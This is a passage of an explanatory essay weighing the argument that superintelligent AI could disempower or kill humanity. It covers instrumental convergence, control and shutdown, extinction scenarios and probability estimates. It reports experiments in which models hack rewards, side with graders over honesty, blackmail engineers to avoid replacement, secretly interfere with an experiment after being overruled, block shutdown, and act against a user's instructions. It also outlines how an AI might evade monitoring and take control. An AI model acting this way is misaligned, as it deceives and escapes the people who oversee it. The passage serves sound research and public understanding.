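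The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. The best reason to doubt the second premise is that training might produce systems that care about roughly what people care about. Much of the writing that language models learn from is about right and wrong, and developers then reward answers that people approve of. Present chatbots do usually try to help.

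Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training rewards behaviour, and that different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. They compare training to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy. Humans today still like sweetness, and have invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Similarly, a model that aims to help people and one that aims to please whoever grades it would score equally well as long as helping was the best way to please the grader. A developer could not tell from the scores alone which aim training had produced.

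The comparison with evolution is imperfect because evolution had no developers checking its results. AI developers can test a model in unusual situations, examine its internal calculations and retrain it when they find a problem. Whether this is enough depends on whether tests reveal a system's real goals, which researchers have begun to study experimentally.

People might also give a system harmful goals on purpose. Yampolskiy considers this the hardest case for sceptics to answer, since better alignment would not help if the person in charge wanted to do harm.

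### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The third premise, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals, meaning goals that are useful for achieving another goal. The usual example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It could make more if it had more metal, energy and factories, and if nobody switched it off. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems would also benefit from more energy and computers, and from staying switched on. Either system could have a reason to harm people without hating them, because people use resources that it could use and might try to shut it down.

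Several mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems that make this more precise. A simplified version considers a system that can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among nine others. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, then

chance that its preferred outcome requires staying on = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%.

With 999 other outcomes, the chance is 99.9%. The weakness of this calculation is its assumption that all the outcomes are equally likely. Developers who train a system to accept shutdown are trying to make one outcome much more likely than the others, and if they succeed, the number of alternatives doesn't matter. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems of this kind.

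Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk depends on a strong version of the thesis that none of its leading defenders has established. It is easy to show that power would be useful for most goals, but the extinction argument requires that AI systems would actually seek power, and enough of it to leave people with none. Most people could do more of what they want with a billion dollars, for instance, but few devote their lives to getting it. Defenders can answer that people hold back partly because trying requires sacrifices and is likely to fail, and that a superintelligence would have less reason to hold back, but this answer makes the third premise depend on the fourth.

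Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a more moderate view, finding "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the idea may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer. A politician, a general and a scientist would each choose a different kind of power. This problem would matter less for a system that could gain control of nearly everything, because that would count as power on any measure.

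Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects the premise for a different reason. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their view, humans have that urge because they evolved as social animals competing for food, mates and status. AI did not evolve this way, so they argued that it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. LeCun also often says that the people who most want power are rarely the most intelligent.

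Russell answered LeCun in an online debate the same year. Even without a survival instinct, a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". LeCun replied that developers would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He has since proposed AI that plans its actions to meet fixed objectives, including safety limits that it can't change.

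Russell is right that LeCun's point about evolution doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because that argument doesn't depend on instincts. LeCun's proposal is a better answer, but it requires developers to write the objectives into the machine, which they can't do with present language models. LeCun accepts this and expects human-level AI to need a different design. If companies reach superintelligence by training larger versions of their present models, it won't have his safeguards.

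The premise also assumes that a superintelligence would pursue goals over a long period, which it might not. A system that answers one question and stops has little use for resources such as a power station. In 2015 Muehlhauser noted that most AI systems did not pursue goals. Apple's Siri, for instance, mostly followed a long list of rules for responding to requests. But he expected this to change as systems became more autonomous. A drone's operator can't list in advance what it should do in every wind, so the operator gives it a destination and lets it find the route. Companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours, and customers would pay more for one that could run a project for a year. Developers could decide not to build such systems, but they are currently competing to build them.

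### What the fate of gorillas shows

Russell calls the most common comparison used to support the fourth premise "the gorilla problem". Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do. Hunters have killed many of them, and people who had nothing against gorillas have destroyed much of their forest for farms, mines and timber. If a difference in intelligence gave humans this power over gorillas, a superintelligence might have similar power over humans.

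The comparison between humans and gorillas shows that physical strength doesn't protect a species from a more intelligent one, and that serious harm doesn't require hatred. It is weaker evidence that intelligence is enough to gain control. An unarmed person alone in a forest still can't do much to a gorilla, and for most of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, it was no great threat to gorillas. Human power grew enormously after people invented farming, writing and industry, although their brains had changed little.

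Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people get most of their power from technology, including AI. As better AI makes people more capable, the gap between people and machines may stay small. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at predicting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks.

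Alexander agrees that there are limits but sees no reason why they should be at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, as researchers found amateurs who did better than the professional experts, and then ways of combining many forecasts that did better still. Anyone who had called an earlier method the limit would have been wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this history supports their view, because the improvements came from people using better tools.

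That reply works only while people add something to what the tools can do alone. For some years after computers began to beat world champions at chess, a person working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but today's programs gain little from human help. If the same happened in planning or research, people using AI would have little advantage over AI working alone.

A superintelligence would also start with advantages that early humans lacked. It would have learned from most of what people have written, so it wouldn't need 300,000 years to rediscover farming and physics. Its operators could run thousands of copies at once, and the copies could share what they learned. It could pay people to do physical work for it. The tests on Zero Energy show that AI agents can already break into some well-defended computer networks.

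The comparison fails in two other ways. First, at least initially, developers design AI, choose what it learns and can turn it off, whereas gorillas never had such control over people. The fourth premise therefore can't be separated from the fifth. Second, gorillas still exist. There are just over a thousand mountain gorillas, more than in the 1980s, because people decided to protect them. Rats have done well despite centuries of people trying to exterminate them. The gorilla comparison therefore supports the claim that humans could lose control of their future much better than it supports the claim that they would all die.

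### Whether people would have time to correct it

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known case that people would have time to correct problems with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, each of which takes time. In their view, AI does most of its good and harm only when people use it, so gradual adoption would give governments, companies and individuals many chances to notice a problem and correct it.

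They also think people can control AI without first solving the alignment problem. Engineers can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and give it only the access its task requires. An AI system could not remove these limits by improving its own design, because they are outside the system. Similarly, a bank that requires two signatures for a large payment is protected even if one manager is dishonest.

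Alexander replies that the least cautious users decide how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals have been slow to adopt AI for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that one such tool missed two-thirds of cases. But doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to approve ChatGPT. In one study Alexander cites, 76% of doctors had used it to help with clinical decisions. AI companies adopt AI even faster, and a superintelligence would first appear there. If it became dangerous while its developers were using it for their own research, slow adoption by everyone else wouldn't protect people.

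Alexander compares controls on AI to good passwords, which stop ordinary criminals but not the intelligence service of a determined state. Organisations that face such opponents still use passwords, but they also try to make sure their staff are loyal. Alexander accepts that monitoring and limited access could work on systems near human level and would gain time, but he doubts that they would contain a system that understood these controls better than the people who designed them.

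The simplest proposal is to switch a dangerous system off. This would work if people recognised the danger and could still reach every copy. A system that had goals of its own and understood its situation might behave well until neither condition held. Present systems don't seem able to do this. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this year's *International AI Safety Report* found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Since the report came out, AI has improved most clearly at getting access to real systems. Improvement at one of these skills would not be enough, but researchers can use the list to decide what to measure.

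Much of the disagreement is about whether people would survive the first serious mistake. LeCun compares AI to jet aircraft, which engineers made very safe by improving them over decades. They could do this because a crash killed only some people, and others could investigate it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would get a second attempt with a superintelligence. Developers would learn something from the failures of weaker systems, but the first system able to take control would differ from them in exactly that ability.

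Some faults also take longer to repair than to discover. Muehlhauser imagines a security expert given three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert can't do it, because such security has to be part of the original design. If AI systems are similar, developers who discover that an almost superintelligent model has the wrong goals may have to start again with a different design while their competitors carry on.

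Much the same evidence about AI self-improvement would change both sides' minds about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide says that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because obstacles outside the system would remain. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still defends their approach but adds the condition "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In an online comment, Narayanan expects people to keep doing the parts of AI research that are too vague to hand over, even if AI does every task that anyone can specify, and thinks this would help them stay in control. That control could fail if companies let AI build its successors without any human involvement. This possibility is more than theoretical, because OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

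### Which premises researchers can test

An older article in Communications of the ACM criticised much of the case for existential risk as resting on "mere logical possibility". That criticism was reasonable when AI could do little beyond narrow tasks such as recognising images and playing games. Researchers can now test parts of every premise, though each premise still involves a judgement about systems that don't exist.

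| Premise | What researchers can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a superintelligence | How fast AI improves, and how much it speeds up AI research | How far above human level the improvement can go |
| Its goals may be unintended | How trained models behave when circumstances change | Whether the results apply to far more capable systems |
| Most goals give reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off | Whether models resist shutdown or seek extra access in tests | Whether a superintelligence would seek enough power to disempower everyone |
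| It could overpower humanity | Separate skills, such as hacking, persuasion and forecasting | Whether those skills would add up to control |
| People would not stop it in time | How often monitoring and shutdown work | Whether people would survive the first serious failure |

The fourth premise depends most on judgement, because nobody could test it fully without risking the disaster. The second and third are the easiest to test by experiment, though a system that can hide its goals could also distort the results.

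Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. Alexander objects that this is no reason to set the risk aside, and recalls that in early March 2020 some people still thought a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about. The two points are compatible, because a serious risk can need precautions while research into its probability continues.

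### Extinction, mass death and loss of power

People who discuss this argument often conflate three outcomes. In a mass death, a disaster kills a large part of humanity, but the survivors can rebuild. In a permanent loss of human power, people may live comfortably but can never again decide what happens to the world. In extinction, every human dies. The five premises lead most directly to a loss of power, and getting from there to extinction takes further argument.

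Killing everyone would be very hard. In 2025 a three-person team at the research organisation RAND tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and asked only whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. It concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if AI fired every warhead. Disease is also unlikely to reach everyone. If a disease killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people, the number left alive would be

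8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000,

and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Even so, the team could not rule out extinction through disease or through deliberate damage to the climate.

It found that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running after society collapsed. No present system has all four. The last is especially hard to achieve because computers depend on power stations, chip factories and repairs, all of which still need people. An AI system that killed its maintenance staff before capable robots could replace them would soon stop working.

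*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The share of the population killed in the bombing was

1,150 ÷ 9 million ≈ 0.013%.

An AI system that took control in this way could then cause extinction slowly, by any method. Another reply is that a superintelligence might find methods that the RAND team didn't consider.

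The Dutch example shows that an attacker can take control of a country with relatively few deaths, but not that the control will last, since the occupation ended after five years when other countries defeated Germany. If a superintelligence controlled the whole world, there would be no outside country to defeat it. The objection also weakens RAND's first requirement. Sailors and the animals they brought wiped out the dodo without anyone intending to, and a system in lasting control could similarly cause human extinction as a side effect of using land and energy for something else. RAND's study is good evidence that a sudden attack would probably leave survivors, but it provides little evidence about what would happen to them under a system that stayed in control.

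People could also lose power without any hostile system, in a process called gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies now have practical reasons to treat people reasonably well, because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Individual income and payroll taxes supply most of the US government's revenue, for example, so it has an interest in people having jobs. If AI did nearly all the work, those reasons would weaken. Each step could look sensible to whoever took it. A company might replace its managers because a competitor had done so, an army might replace soldiers to save lives, and officials might follow AI advice because it was usually better than their own judgment. Eventually people might be unable to reverse these changes, even though every AI system had done what its owner intended.

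This argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, as in the strong jobs objection, and on political institutions failing to adapt. It does not depend on the second and third premises, so aligning each system with its owner would not be enough to prevent the outcome. Whether institutions would fail to adapt is very uncertain. Voters could keep their rights, and pensioners already have political influence without working. But pensioners live in societies that still rely on other people's work, and no country has yet had to protect its citizens' power when it needed hardly any of them. Some states that live on oil revenue are a partial warning, because rulers who don't depend on taxes can more easily ignore the public. Citizens of these states have usually survived, and often prospered, while having little say in how their country is run.

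## Experiments on whether AI systems pursue unintended goals

The OpenAI research model that reached the internet in September may have had a goal its developers didn't intend, or it may just have used whatever route was open to finish its task. A single incident can't settle this, because nobody knows what the model would have done under slightly different conditions. Controlled experiments are better evidence, and those on AI models' goals mainly test two premises of the extinction argument. The first is that a system's goals may not be the intended ones, and the second, called instrumental convergence, is that most goals would give a system reasons to gain power.

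### How training can reward the wrong thing

Developers can only score what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs that calculate tax, and scores each program by running it on ten sample households. A program scores 1 if it gets all ten right and 0 otherwise. Honest attempts succeed 60% of the time. A program that just lists the ten expected answers always scores 1, but is useless for any other household. If the model starts by writing such a program in 1% of its attempts, its average score is

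0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.604.

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that scores above average more likely. The useless programs score 0.396 above the average and honest attempts score 0.004 below it, so training makes the useless programs more common. Unless the developers notice, almost all the programs the model writes will eventually be useless.

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered this in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* when they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how worrying its findings looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They fixed most of the problem by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models without hidden bad behaviour among those it investigated.

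A model can learn a trick like this as a habit, without using information about how developers score it. In reward-seeking, the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, the program or AI model that scores it. Reward-seeking is harder to detect than a habit of cheating because the model behaves well whenever it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

### Siding with the grader

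In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues present a way to measure reward-seeking. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

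Each copy then worked on a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. Højmark and colleagues ran about 300 attempts for each copy.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It nearly always kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The preferences of OpenAI's leaders made much less difference.

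Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions might simply respond more to whatever they read. They set up disagreements between authorities over harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law, the model followed the grader more often as training went on, on average across 14 sets of tasks. Training had little effect on the model's choices when the disagreement did not involve the grader. The method also correctly identified the favored authority in models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please one.

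The result may not apply to all models. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the versions tested had not been through safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

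### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to let researchers measure these pressures instead of arguing about them in general terms. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

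A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 training attempts. If they cover 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets

10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000

chances to earn a reward. If they cover 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10. Working out what the grader will reward is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way. An earlier and simpler model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough.

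Sincerely doing what the developers want is also useful across many tasks, so the prediction does not by itself support an alarming conclusion. It explains why training would favour general strategies over narrow tricks, but not which general strategy it would favour. That depends partly on how often the grader rewards something the developers did not want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

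### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers selected, but only 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often such a model misbehaves.

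Betley's team also trained models on the same code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that training it to write bad code for unsuspecting users makes it act like a malicious character in general.

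*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this explanation on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The experimenters found a pattern of internal activity that was present before the harmful training. When they removed the pattern throughout that training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to the original model, without any harmful training, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the misalignment, at least in that model, because the experimenters could both prevent and produce the behaviour.

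Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow harmful training spread to other behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody can test them against one another. It also cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommend harmful things. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicts where the effect will appear.

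### From blackmail to sabotage

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as agents in invented workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that models from every developer sometimes did similar things when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Anthropic called this agentic misalignment. The company knew of no cases outside experiments at the time, according to a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

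Newer Claude models rarely blackmail anyone in the original test, but researchers have found other problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, 20 times each, in a scenario that put the model in charge of an experiment at an imaginary AI laboratory. According to the records in the scenario, the model had objected to the experiment on ethical grounds and the team had decided to go ahead anyway.

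| Model | Secretly interfered | Interfered but told the team | Did not interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The seven models not in the table never interfered secretly either. Twenty runs are too few to show that a model never would, since one that did so 14% of the time would still have a

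0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 5%

chance of getting through all 20 without doing it. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they developed the scenario largely by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might do worse in a scenario tailored to them.

Another scenario produced two opposite failures. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a founder who was closing down a company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, it helped him hide the payment from investors, though it later refused to falsify the board's minutes. In another, it warned the investors while he was away, although he had told it to stop taking actions. Training a model to obey its user more would discourage it from acting against instructions like this, but could make it more likely to help a user deceive others.

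### Alignment training that worked

Anthropic has traced much of the blackmail to a gap in its safety training. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), this training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. The researchers think that when a model had tools and faced a dilemma of its own, it relied instead on expectations about how an AI would behave, which it had probably learned from science fiction stories in its original training text.

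Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to the test. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, produced similarly good results. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

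The advice conversations gave the most encouraging result because they were so unlike the test. Training on examples that resemble a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

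OpenAI has run a broader experiment with better controls. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

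Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of the ten tests checked, so the reward mattered, not just the topics. In another version, the model cheated less on programming tasks even though all the added conversations were about health. Good behaviour, like misalignment, seems able to spread from narrow training. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others.

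However, a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on many of these tests. Højmark and colleagues warn of this problem with alignment tests in general. Repeating their experiment before and after alignment training would show whether the training reduces reward-seeking or only teaches the model which behaviour scores well.

### The lesson of the chimpanzees

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises much of this work and compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers reported impressive moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers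 had been prompting Nim without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues think AI could one day scheme against people, but say that many experiments are too weak to show whether it already does. One of their examples is the often repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out computers. But a researcher suggested the website and operated the browser, and nobody has published the full transcript.

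Critics also say that many studies lack a proper control. In one, a model gave wrong answers after researchers instructed it to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In others, researchers told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down. A model might waver in the same way if it received contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend, and that wouldn't be considered a threat to humanity. Contradictory instructions don't explain every case, because some models blocked a shutdown even after researchers had explicitly told them not to.

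The staged blackmail scenario is also weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, because it closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. They also object when researchers write that a model "pretends" or is "willing" to do harm, because these words suggest a stable character with desires of its own.

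Anthropic's later work partly supports the idea that the models were playing a role. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it were continuing a story about some other AI. But an agent playing a blackmailer can still send a real email. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to get the decision reversed. Whether the agent was playing a role makes little difference to the victim, but it matters more for predicting what the system will do next, because a role may end when the situation changes.

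Words such as "wants" can also be useful shorthand. Saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen helps an opponent predict its moves and does not imply that the program has feelings. The shorthand becomes misleading when people use it to predict behaviour in untested situations.

Recent studies answer some of these criticisms better than others. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a measurable difference in behaviour, so readers can accept their result without believing that o3 desires anything. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs each kind of harmful training with a similar harmless one. Lynch and colleagues report how many runs went wrong and have published the transcripts, but they searched for scenarios that would produce failures. The artificial settings may have become a bigger problem, because models can now often recognise a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini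 3.1 Pro noted that it might be in a test.

### From unintended goals to power

The evidence that AI systems can behave in unintended ways is strong. Several teams have produced such behaviour with proper controls, and some of it appeared in training that was not meant to cause it. The o3 experiment goes further by showing one model following something other than its developers' wishes across different tasks. This evidence supports the second premise of the extinction argument, that a superintelligence's goals may not be the intended ones. It does not show that those goals would almost certainly be wrong, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and the successes of alignment training are evidence against that stronger claim.

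There is much less evidence that a far more capable system would seek power. Gemini secretly changed an experiment, but it did not try to gain lasting control of the laboratory. The o3 versions broke a promise to complete a single task. The closest examples are blackmail to avoid replacement and blocking a shutdown, since both keep a system running. But these come from staged scenarios, and Anthropic has greatly reduced the blackmail. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward-seeking system might eventually try to take control of its own scoring. It would have a reason to do so only if it cared about future scores, which their experiment did not test.

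Greater capability could ease the problem or worsen it, because a more capable system would understand its developers' intentions better but would also be better at working out what a grader rewards and when it is being tested. These experiments are therefore weak evidence for power-seeking by a superintelligence, though they make it more plausible than the theoretical argument alone did. A more direct test would give agents long tasks and the chance to collect money, computing power or access that the tasks don't require. If more capable models took more of these resources, even after alignment training and without any hint in the instructions to do so, the case for the third premise would be much stronger.

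## Estimates of the chance of extinction

No experiment can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes three other ways to estimate a risk. An insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers and assumes that next year will be much the same. Astronomers can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. Without records or a theory, a forecaster can only weigh the arguments and choose a number that expresses how strongly they believe the conclusion.

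Estimates for AI rest on judgement alone, because nobody has built a superintelligence and no theory predicts how often one would escape human control. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But those deaths involve present systems, and the worry is about future ones.

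### Carlsmith's calculation

Forecasters can make a judgement easier to examine by splitting it into steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The term means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a permanent loss of human power could count even if nobody died. Each of Carlsmith's six probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, which is why multiplying them gives the chance of all six:

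0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

The table gives the steps and the overall result if only one of the six estimates changes by 10 percentage points.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
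| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

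Changing any one of the six probabilities by 10 points makes little difference, but changing them all does. Lowering all six by 10 points gives 1.6%, and raising them all by 10 points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Slightly more pessimism at every step would be enough to produce that increase.

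### How multiplying steps can mislead

People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, which lowers the result of a long multiplication. Suppose that six steps each really have a 95% chance, but a cautious forecaster never goes above 80%. The true answer is

0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 74%,

while the forecaster gets

0.80<sup>6</sup> ≈ 26%.

Forecasters may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. In a world where AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for instance, people would probably have discovered that it was harder to control than they had hoped. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems, and adds that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps were false. Soares thinks 5% is much too low, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

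*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects to listing the steps to disaster instead of the steps to safety. If people had to succeed at six things to be safe, with an 80% chance at each, the chance of safety would be 26%, so the same arithmetic would make disaster look likely. Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps and got about 5% again, but he chose its probabilities to be consistent with the original ones, so it is not an independent check.

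There is an opposite worry, that the steps share assumptions which could make every estimate too high. One person chose all six numbers with one picture of the future in mind, in which advanced AI plans ahead and power is useful to it. If that picture made each number a fifth too high, the result would be too high by a factor of

1.2<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.

Carlsmith admits that he is generally suspicious of such specific stories about the future, and that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it.

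In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate the chances of the same six steps. Their answers appear in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* They gave the first three steps higher chances than Carlsmith had, at 80%, 90% and 58%. But they gave only 25% to serious harm, 5% to a permanent loss of human power and 40% to that loss being a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 0.2%, whereas their estimate for all six together was 1%. A gap like this would be expected if multiplication lowers estimates, although the median answers for each step don't have to multiply to the median answer for all six. In response, Carlsmith only slightly lowered the estimate that had replaced his original 5%, partly because he didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments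 very persuasive and partly because whether a loss of power is a catastrophe is an ethical question, on which forecasters have no special skill.

### What AI researchers say

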